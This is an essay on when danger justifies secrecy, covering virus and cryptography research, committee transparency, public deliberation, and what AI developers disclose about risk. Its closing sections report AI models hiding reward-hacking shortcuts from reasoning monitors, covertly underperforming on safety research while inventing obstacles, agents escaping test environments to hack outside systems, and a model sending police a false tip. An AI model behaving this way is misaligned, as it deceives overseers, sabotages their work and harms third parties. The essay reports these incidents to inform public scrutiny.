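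One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had designed the March meeting to produce this result. He had some reason for concern, because the National Institutes of Health had funded both experiments and also managed the board. But Fouchier had also given the board relevant information by clarifying that his virus did not kill ferrets as it spread through the air. Many people thought it did, and few outsiders could correct them while the paper was secret. Withholding the details had made it harder for the public to judge the size of the danger.

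The dispute delayed full publication by a few months and led the government to adopt a policy of reviewing such research earlier. Nobody is known to have misused the papers since. That is weak evidence that they were safe to publish, because even a serious risk might not have led to misuse yet.

### The code-breakers and the professors

The influenza board had no obvious reason to want the virus research to fail. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, was in a more awkward position when academics began to compete with it in the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. The next year, three computer scientists at MIT devised a practical version called RSA, and that August *Scientific American* described it and invited readers to write to MIT for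 the full paper.

In July 1977 an NSA employee had written to the professional society for electrical engineers, warning that publishing such research might violate weapons export laws, which also covered cryptography. The agency said he had acted on his own. MIT delayed sending out the paper while it took legal advice, then mailed it to thousands of people. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two of his students' papers because Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

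In 1978 the US government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, then withdrew it after protests. Justice Department lawyers advised that year that using the arms rules to restrict academic papers was unconstitutional. The public did not learn of this advice until congressional hearings in 1980, so for two years researchers worried about legal action that the government's own lawyers considered unconstitutional.

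The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then turned to negotiation. In 1981 a mostly academic group recommended that cryptographers voluntarily show their papers to the agency before publishing, but remain free to ignore its objections. Only one member, Davida, dissented. Some researchers took part in the review, and the agency asked for few changes.

Inman had a genuine security concern, because foreign governments that adopted better codes would be harder to spy on. But secrecy could not have contained the ideas for long. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had discovered the principles of public-key cryptography by 1974 and told nobody outside government until 1997. Academics found them independently within a few years. Their published work became the basis of secure shopping and banking on the internet. Someone whose job was to intercept messages could easily have undervalued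 that benefit.

### The weaknesses of 2026

AI models have reopened this dispute because they can now find flaws in cryptography that human experts missed. When no one depends on the flawed system, developers can publish everything. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that nobody yet used to protect real systems. Exploiting the weakness cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards competition the day after Anthropic published.

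Google had tried a more restrictive approach in March, when its researchers found that a quantum computer could break a common form of encryption with far fewer resources than experts had thought. They wanted to disclose the size of the danger but not how the attack worked. Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that they published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true while revealing nothing about why. They said the attack would require 1,175 logical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Earlier estimates had been at least 20 times higher, and the record at the time was just under 100.

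The method stayed secret for only a few days. Outside researchers also found that the first version of the proof could be used to "prove" false claims, including that the attack needed none of the logical operations any such program must perform. Google's team corrected the proof in April. The idea is still promising because it would let outsiders verify how large a danger is without learning how to cause it, but they must be able to check the proof itself.

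On 16 November, two weeks before publishing, Anthropic showed outside cryptographers its new results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several "post-quantum" standards that should withstand quantum computers. Rumours spread in the meantime. Thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that AI companies were almost certainly withholding discoveries of this kind. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson then posted a scrambled version of the paper's title, which people decoded by the next morning. *Nature* had meanwhile asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption.

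The published attack was harmless in practice because it would take more computation than known attacks. Elliot Glazer, a critic quoted by thezvi, blamed the panic on "everyone who kept this secret for weeks". Knodel (2026), in *When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, instead blames people who speculated before the review was over. A two-week review by specialists is reasonable, but Anthropic might have calmed people by saying early that the results did not threaten any system in use.

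Two days later, on 2 December, American security agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries that did affect cryptography in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat, but the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI explained in a joint statement on 5 December that these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. VandeHei reports that three companies, including Google, told the government they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. That is more worrying than the agencies' assessment, although both may be true.

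The public also doesn't know for certain whether the companies have paused the research, as the government reportedly asked. The joint statement neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause. The news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took the statement to mean that tests were continuing. A day later Reuters reported that all three companies had paused. According to the summary in Faisal's *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026), Reuters said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. Both reports might be true if the companies still test what each new model can do but have stopped looking for new attacks.

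According to the same account, the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, limit what commercial users can do, and give the agency a first look at important findings. Because the NSA breaks codes, it could use these findings before anyone fixed the flaws they revealed. Its public call for everyone to adopt stronger encryption is evidence that it is not simply trying to keep the weaknesses for itself, but outsiders could not check how it handled the next weakness.

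Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, proposed a middle course the day before the joint statement. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, since defenders may need time to respond, but opposes slowing the research itself. Like the two companies, Goldwasser thinks cryptography earns trust by withstanding attack. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a firm that sells encryption products, which the article discloses.

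The history of public-key cryptography supports her claim that discoveries will spread. The claim is less convincing over months, because defenders would benefit from even a short delay if they used it to replace vulnerable systems. A pause might provide that delay if only a few companies have models capable of these discoveries. Careful disclosure also does not prevent the theft of unpublished findings, which intelligence officials fear. A pause would be hardest to justify if it stopped researchers from testing the replacements, so it matters that those who issued the joint statement refused to say what has stopped.

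### Does danger justify silence?

Danger justifies some silence, but people who make this claim often treat everything about a hazard as equally dangerous. The case for silence is strongest for instructions that would let someone cause the harm. Even then it can fail, because the same details may help defenders. Twelve members of the influenza board thought it did fail, and six disagreed.

Whether to explain how a danger works depends largely on who has to fix it. HAWK's designers needed an explanation to see that their system was not worth saving. Banks replacing vulnerable encryption in 2026 do not need one, because they can adopt the post-quantum standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, so the companies have a good reason to withhold their methods for now. That reason will weaken as people replace the old systems, though messages already intercepted and stored could remain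 at risk.

Information about the size of a danger usually helps an attacker less, and people need it to respond sensibly. In February 2025 the European Space Agency estimated a 2.8 per cent chance that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032, and within a week reduced it to 0.001 per cent as astronomers made more observations. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* recommends similar updates for cryptography, with short, dated statements of what experts know, what remains confidential and what people should do. Unlike an asteroid estimate, however, a precise figure for the computing power needed to break a code might help a hostile government choose which code to attack. The outside cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack, but a complete list would also identify, by omission, those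 that had not.

Silence about whether a danger exists is the hardest to defend, because people cannot protect themselves from something they have never heard of. It may be reasonable for a short time while someone prepares a fix, or when merely knowing that a weapon is possible would set off a race to build it. It is less reasonable when the harm is years away and an early warning gives everyone time to prevent it, as with mirror bacteria. This kind of secret is also hard to keep. Flyorov inferred one from missing papers. In early December 2026, a senior OpenAI researcher flatly denied a false rumour about a mathematical breakthrough, so silence about a true rumour would now be more revealing.

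Officials can also use a real security concern to hide something embarrassing. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians sued for the accident report. The Air Force refused on grounds of national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. A victim's daughter obtained the report in 2000. It contained little about the secret equipment but described maintenance failures, including missing heat shields. A later court refused to reopen the case, reasoning that even details about the aircraft might have been sensitive at the time. Even if they were, the Air Force could have removed those details and still told the widows about the heat shields.

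Outsiders often can't tell which motive is behind a decision to withhold information. In October 2024, about 40 researchers took part in a US government exercise that found 139 new ways around the safeguards of AI systems. The government never published the results. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites people familiar with the matter who said officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. Officials could plausibly have claimed that the report would help attackers, since it presumably described the weaknesses in detail. But that would not have explained why they also withheld the number of weaknesses and a general account of what had gone wrong. Redactions in AI companies' risk reports raise the same suspicion, and only someone who has read the removed text can settle it.

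## Are risky decisions argued better in public or behind closed doors?

Some officials say they meet in private to guard dangerous information, but many say instead that people argue better without an audience. If people do argue better in private, a developer or regulator might make safer decisions behind closed doors even when nothing said there could help an attacker.

### How an audience changes an argument

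The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster made an influential argument for public debate, based on what he called the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Speakers with selfish motives cannot win over an audience by admitting them, so they have to offer reasons that other people could accept. A company that wants a licence will talk about patients and jobs, not its share price. Even if it is insincere, it then has to accept conditions that protect patients or look hypocritical.

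Elster also saw drawbacks to public debate. He compared the convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787, which met in secret, with the French assembly of 1789–91, which debated in front of crowded galleries. The Americans could change their minds without embarrassment, while the French deputies tried to please the crowd and sometimes feared it. James Madison, a delegate to the American convention, later said that it would never have agreed on a constitution if it had debated in public. He was defending his own work, though, and his claim can't be tested.

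In "Behind Closed Doors", the political theorist Simone Chambers accepts that speakers in public have to appeal to the common good, but warns that they may do so with shallow slogans, flattery and a show of firmness. In private they can explore a difficult argument and concede a point. But if everyone in the room has similar interests, they may rely on reasons that nobody outside would accept. Atomic Energy Commission officials had this problem in 1965, when only one commissioner asked how their reasoning about reactor insurance would look to the public.

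Experts have another motive for hiding their arguments, because disagreement can make them look incompetent. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) presents a simple model of this. A committee must approve or reject a project that is equally likely to turn out well or badly. Competent members always judge it correctly, while incompetent members do no better than chance. Nobody knows for certain who is competent, including the members themselves, but they all want to appear competent. Two competent members would never disagree, so any disagreement shows that at least one member is incompetent.

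Suppose a committee has two members, each with a 50 per cent chance of being competent. Outsiders should raise that estimate to 60 per cent for each if they learn that the two agreed, and lower it to 33 per cent if they learn that the two disagreed. Both members therefore gain by appearing to agree, whatever they said to each other in private. Swank and colleagues predict that if the public insists on watching the meeting, the members will hold another one beforehand, settle their differences there, and perform their agreement in public.

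In this model, closed meetings can also distort the decision. If a project should go ahead only when every member favours it, approval makes the committee look united, while rejection suggests a split. Members who care enough about their reputations may approve a project that some of them judged bad. This would be a serious fault in a committee that licenses reactors or releases AI models.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

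An accident at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, allowed researchers to test some of these ideas. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates. When every seat is filled, seven governors and 12 regional bank presidents join the discussion, but only 12 of the 19 vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed the tapes were then erased, and did not know that staff had also kept typed transcripts.

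Most members found out in October 1993, when Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The committee nevertheless agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said when they thought their words were private with what they said when they knew outsiders would eventually see them. The change also came as a surprise and was not a response to any problem with the committee's debates.

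Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts to test whether publication discouraged disagreement, and found that it did. Meade had coded whether each voting member disagreed aloud with Greenspan's proposal, and whether the member then voted against it. Swank and colleagues counted the dissents in her data for the four years on either side of 1993, with 32 meetings in each period:

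| | 1989–92 | 1994–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Dissents voiced in discussion | 48 | 27 |
| by governors | 17 | 5 |
| by regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |

Voiced dissent fell by 71 per cent among the governors but only 29 per cent among the regional presidents. Swank and colleagues think the governors had moved their arguments elsewhere. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan discussed policy with the governors before each meeting, without the regional presidents. Meyer found that the board's discussion the day before was a much truer exchange of ideas than the formal meeting, where members read out prepared remarks.

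This fits the prediction about private meetings beforehand, which Greenspan had also made to Congress. But Meyer joined after the change, so he could not say from experience whether such private discussions were new. Dissent might also have fallen because interest rates became easier to agree on. Swank and colleagues doubt this, because the committee departed from its previously signalled course at eight meetings in the later period and only five in the earlier one.

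Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for both benefits and costs of transparency. They used software to count words, questions and figures in the transcripts and to identify the topics each member discussed. They also separated the two main parts of each meeting. In the first, members reported on the economy after weeks of preparation. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded.

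After 1993 the members' reports on the economy contained 53 per cent more numbers. The policy discussion became less of a conversation, as members spoke 30 per cent more words but made 16 per cent fewer separate statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. Some of this might have happened anyway, since economics was becoming more technical. The staff also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which could have removed some short interruptions.

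To isolate the effect of publicity, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans. A newcomer has more to gain from impressing future readers, because outsiders already know how good a veteran is. If publicity changes behaviour through people's concern for their careers, it should change newcomers more. For each kind of behaviour y, such as the number of figures a member quotes, they estimated:

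y = member's usual level + average for that meeting + η × experience + φ × experience × T

Experience is the member's years in the Federal Reserve system, and T is 0 before November 1993 and 1 from then on. The average for each meeting removes anything that affected everyone that day, such as a recession. η allows for people changing as they gain experience, so φ shows whether the effect of experience changed after November 1993. For figures quoted in the first part of the meeting, φ was −0.21. A newcomer's count therefore rose by about 20 × 0.21 = 4.2 more figures per meeting than that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience, which is about half the earlier average of 8.3.

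Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics when they reported on the economy, which suggests that they had prepared more. In the policy discussion, they became more cautious. Their separate statements fell by 34 per cent and their questions by 52 per cent relative to the same veteran, and they kept to a narrower set of topics.

The evidence on dissent is weaker. Hansen and colleagues used the topics members discussed to estimate how likely each was to disagree with Greenspan, and found no significant change for the committee as a whole. Newcomers became about 3.5 per cent more likely than veterans to agree with him, but when they repeated the comparison using dissents coded from the transcripts, the difference was not significant. The raw counts show a large fall in dissent, but how much of that fall publicity caused is uncertain.

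Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was probably at least as large as the loss from conformity, because newcomers became more influential. They measured influence by how closely the topics a member raised matched those that colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, raised later. By one version of this measure, newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 12 per cent relative to veterans', though other versions gave much smaller increases. However, a newcomer who guessed what Greenspan wanted to talk about would also score well. The measure also does not show that interest rates were set any better, as Hansen and colleagues acknowledge.

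The Bank of England tried to combine the benefits of private and public debate. Members of its rate-setting committee debated freely on the first day of each meeting and read out prepared explanations of their positions on the second. In 2015 the bank agreed to publish transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting. This protects exploratory discussion and still makes each member defend a position on the record. A safety board could do the same, but outsiders would not learn about objections that members raised on the first day and dropped by the second.

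### Which mistake is worse?

In decisions about dangerous technologies, unlike those about interest rates, one possible mistake is much worse than the other, so transparency in a committee can be useful even if it makes the discussion worse. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* compares committees that keep their discussions and votes secret with committees that publish either their votes alone or both. In its model, either kind of openness stops members from pooling what they know, but it also makes a committee less likely to change the status quo when it should have left things alone. Openness therefore leaves the people the committee serves better off if a mistaken change would be harmful enough. In a laboratory experiment, committees made errors in largely the pattern the model predicts.

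If the status quo is a city without a reactor, this result favours openness, because wrongly approving the reactor is the worse mistake. The implication is less clear for a company that already plans to release a product on a fixed date. Its managers may treat the release as the status quo and a delay as the change that needs justifying, in which case an open committee might be too reluctant to stop the release.

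*Secret Government* (2021) argues that legislators should deliberate behind closed doors, provided that they are chosen in a particular way and specific outside mechanisms hold them to account. The Federal Reserve's experience is compatible with this. It cannot settle whether public deliberation is better, because committee members knew only that people would read their words five years later, and nobody outside could answer their arguments before they set interest rates. The studies show how experts behave when they are recorded, but not whether outsiders would have improved the decision by joining in.

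### Can lay people judge a technical risk?

Organisers who want to involve outsiders must first decide whom to invite. An ordinary public meeting attracts people with time, confidence and strong feelings. A citizens' assembly uses a lottery instead. For Britain's national climate assembly in 2020, organisers sent letters to 30,000 randomly chosen addresses. About 1,700 people volunteered, and a computer selected 110 of them to match the population in age, sex, education, ethnicity, region and concern about climate change. The lottery removes much of the bias but not all of it, since no one volunteered from about 94 per cent of the households.

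The American political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, which usually involves more people and does not ask them to write joint recommendations. Organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing papers, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts. They then repeat the survey to see how opinion changed when people had a chance to learn about the subject.

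Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, review research on deliberative events and report that participants learn facts, revise their views in response to evidence and become more willing to accept outcomes they did not want. They advocate more deliberation, so they have a reason to stress its successes, but they also acknowledge that a typical citizens' assembly has only 50 to 200 members and that even well-funded deliberative polls seldom include more than a few hundred people. Bächtiger and Beste (2017) conclude more cautiously that a good fraction of citizens can approach the standards of good deliberation.

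In 2017, South Korea asked a citizens' panel whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had promised to scrap them, but after taking office he paused construction and left the choice to the panel. Organisers surveyed 20,000 people and chose 500 to represent the country. The 471 who completed the process studied materials from both sides for about a month, then met for three days to hear experts and debate. They voted by 59.5 to 40.5 per cent to finish the reactors. A small majority also said that the country should rely less on nuclear power. Moon accepted the verdict, and construction resumed.

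The change in opinion was smaller than it looks. In the opening survey, 37 per cent wanted to finish the reactors, 28 per cent wanted to stop and 36 per cent were undecided. Among people who already had a view, supporters led by about 57 to 43, which is close to the final result. The panel mainly helped undecided people make up their minds, although some individuals may have switched sides in both directions. Members could also distinguish between finishing two reactors and expanding nuclear power, which a yes-or-no referendum on nuclear energy would not have let them do. Nobody can say whether they judged the danger correctly, and the same is true of the citizens who reviewed DNA research in Cambridge.

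Opinion moved much further in Texas. Between 1996 and 1998 eight electricity companies, whose regulator required them to consult their customers, held deliberative polls on how to supply more power. The share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about half before the discussions to more than four-fifths afterwards. The companies invested in wind power, and in 1999 the state legislature required them to supply more renewable energy. The participants' support was not the only cause of these changes, but these private companies consulted the public before deciding and acted on the views they heard.

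Governments often fail to act on the proposals that come out of public debate. The French citizens' convention on climate brought together 150 people chosen by lot, and President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". He then rejected some of the 149 proposals, and his government weakened others. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their work at an average of 3.3 out of 10.

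The French case may be worse than most. The OECD collected nearly 300 deliberative processes but had data on what happened to the recommendations for only 55. In about three-quarters of those, authorities carried out more than half of what the citizens proposed. That figure probably overstates how often governments follow such advice, because officials have more reason to keep track of advice they followed. It also counts a recommendation for a new bicycle lane the same as one to cancel a reactor. Bächtiger and Beste note that some theorists do not think such forums should have much influence on policy, since their members are not accountable to voters. A government can meet this objection by publishing its reasons when it rejects a recommendation and leaving the final vote to parliament.

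### Britain debates genetically modified crops

In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?" on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. An independent board ran it, and anyone could take part. People held more than 600 local meetings in six weeks and returned about 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of those who replied said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

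Critics objected that the participants had selected themselves, and that campaigners could fill the meetings and send in the forms. Independent researchers who evaluated the debate surveyed a representative sample of the public soon afterwards and found that 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it, and about 40 per cent did neither. Opponents outnumbered supporters in the wider public too, but the open debate had made the hostility look far stronger than it was and had almost completely hidden the large undecided group.

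The organisers had foreseen this problem, so they also recruited 77 people who were not already involved in the issue and brought them together in small groups twice, two weeks apart. As these people learned more, they became more worried about the risks but also more willing to accept some possible benefits, such as new medicines. The critics were right about the questionnaires, but the debate's finding of public unease did not depend on campaigners alone.

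The debate's timing was a more basic fault. The results of the government's large field trials of how GM crops affect wildlife came out in October, three months after the debate had closed, so participants had to argue without the best evidence. In March 2004 ministers rejected the varieties of beet and oilseed rape that had harmed wildlife in the trials, and approved a maize variety in principle. These decisions followed the trial results more closely than they followed the public debate. Bayer, which made the maize, withdrew it weeks later because it considered the government's conditions too costly, and no GM crop went into commercial production.

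### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have borrowed some of these methods to ask how their products should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot, which is a list of principles that a company uses to train a model. The organisers chose participants to resemble the adult population. Participants voted online on proposed rules and could add their own, and they contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. They did not discuss the rules with one another, so the exercise was closer to a poll than to an assembly.

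Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "public constitution" and found that about half of its ideas overlapped with those in the company's own constitution. It then trained a small experimental model on each constitution. The two models were about equally capable, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for its products, but it added one principle from the exercise, on respecting the rights of disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, released in March 2024.

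OpenAI ran a larger international exercise in 2025 called collective alignment. It showed just over 1,000 people from 19 countries several possible answers to sensitive questions and asked which they preferred and why. It then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI drafted changes, adopted some and postponed or declined others. In Rowe and Frewer's terms this was consultation, because the company collected opinions and decided alone what to do with them.

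In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested whether an AI agent could interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf. They asked 746 people to divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

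Each person tried three methods: joining the discussion directly, having their agent join it, and being interviewed by a single AI model that wrote the budget alone. Most people preferred to speak for themselves, but they liked having an agent better than relying on the single model. The agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness.

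These ratings measure how people felt about a process that involved little human disagreement. Even in the direct discussion, the other four speakers were AI agents playing invented people. In an earlier trial of 1,000 discussions among agents alone, every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents had already agreed on a policy. Anthis and colleagues changed the task to dividing a budget because that forced the agents to compete.

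People could also game the agents. In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, people got a budget closer to their wishes if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or demand specific numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The company that designs such a system could therefore tilt the outcome by setting the order of speakers or choosing the model, without changing anyone's opinion. Anthis and colleagues recommend cautious exploration, and want agents to amplify what people say without replacing them. Enríquez and colleagues would keep AI further from the decision, using it to summarise, translate and moderate while people do the arguing themselves.

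Anthis and colleagues also suggest that agents could help the public contribute to decisions that depend on confidential information. An agent might read a risk assessment that its owner is not allowed to see and use it to argue on her behalf. This would be a new way to reconcile secrecy with public participation, but the owner could not check whether the agent had understood the danger or represented her well. Someone other than the developer would have to check this for her.

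Participants in the 2023 and 2025 exercises could say how a chatbot should answer, and those in 2026 could say which safety work deserved more money, but none were asked whether the company should build more powerful models. Such groups' lack of authority to decide for everyone is no reason not to ask them. South Korea's panel also lacked that authority, but the president let it decide whether to finish two reactors on which builders had already spent more than a billion dollars.

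## What do AI developers disclose about risk, and what do they withhold?

Anyone judging whether an AI company should build a more powerful model would depend mostly on that company's own account of the danger, whereas South Korea's citizens' panel could study material from both sides before it voted. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that AI companies have supplied most of the available detail about the technology and its risks, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves.

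### What the companies publish

Developers publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what dangers they found. Outsiders run some of the tests. OpenAI has let independent groups examine early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these groups examined deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. But the company's own staff write the card. The lead writer of the GPT-6 Astra card resigned soon after it appeared and said AI companies were not being nearly careful enough.

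A risk report covers all of a company's models up to a certain date and argues for an estimate of the overall danger they pose. In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic released it with an internal review and an outside review by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they are.

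Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is far longer. Its section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, makes its argument in eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and the third is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The section also lists ways the argument could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This layout helps critics say which claim fails instead of disputing a single verdict of "low", but they still need the evidence behind that claim.

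### What the law gives the public and what it gives officials

California's Senate Bill 53 makes some of this disclosure compulsory but keeps incident reports out of the state's public records. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The state must publish an anonymised summary of the incident reports each year, beginning in 2027.

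The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries resulting from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model that sent a false report to the police would probably not count as an incident.

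New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety procedures and report any incident to the state within 72 hours.

Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice completed in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive material. They must report serious incidents to officials within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

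Employees can disclose what a company withholds, but the law mostly directs them to officials rather than the public. California protects employees who work on critical safety risks from punishment by developers if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. These rules do not protect employees who go to the press. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, does protect public disclosure in some cases, such as when officials have failed to respond or the danger is imminent.

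### Models that only the company uses

A developer can use a powerful model on its own work for months before selling it, and may never sell it. California's law keeps developers' summaries of the risks from internal use confidential, so what the public learns depends largely on the company. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2 that it had no plans to sell. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR later identified Models 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking.

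Public models alone give a misleading picture of the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi observes that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a constant rate of progress with a single jump at Mythos, which the released models alone do not. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, the figure in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, to about 1.9 times.

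Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, complains that Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding rules on internal deployment. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and replied that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of Senate Bill 53 than the one that passed. Both men may be right, because a company can lobby for a strict law and still write its own compliance document to promise as little as the law allows.

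### Bad news that developers volunteered

Developers have nevertheless published things that a company seeking only to reassure the public would have left out. The August risk report raised Anthropic's estimate of the danger from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and most news coverage led with that. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers a different admission more serious. Filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists further admissions, including that Anthropic had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and that agents with access to sensitive resources had operated unmonitored. All of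 this was public, but it was in a 186-page document, so most people could hear of it only after journalists and bloggers had found it.

Google disclosed a training error in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October 2026. Modern models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. During one training run, Google accidentally exposed this reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who read only its reasoning might have wrongly concluded that its behaviour had improved. Google used the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

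Three weeks later, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had been underperforming on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had watched the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety tasks and 16 per cent in the others. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

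The drop coincided with ethical doubts from the model, and OpenAI conceded that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, would arguably have been right. It also admitted that its monitors had mostly missed the behaviour and that it had not found the exact cause. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results.

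These admissions are useful to people outside OpenAI and Google, because other developers also rely on written reasoning and automated monitors. They are good evidence that the two companies disclose some embarrassing cases, but much weaker evidence that they disclose all of them, since an outsider would not know about any they left out. The companies also chose when to publish and how to describe what had happened.

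### Incidents in 2026

A developer has less control over what the public learns when its model harms someone else, because the victim can also disclose what happened. Several such cases became public in the second half of 2026. In one, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests.

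| 2026 | Event or notice |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI has told the public about the Hugging Face break-in; Anthropic starts to search its own records |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 sends Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the gap in its bioweapon filters, which had ended in April |
| Week of 7 September | Anthropic announces that METR will investigate four cases in which its models hacked outside systems |
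| September | OpenAI confirms that its agents had interfered with federal government websites |
| Late September | Anthropic discovers further incidents on government and other systems |
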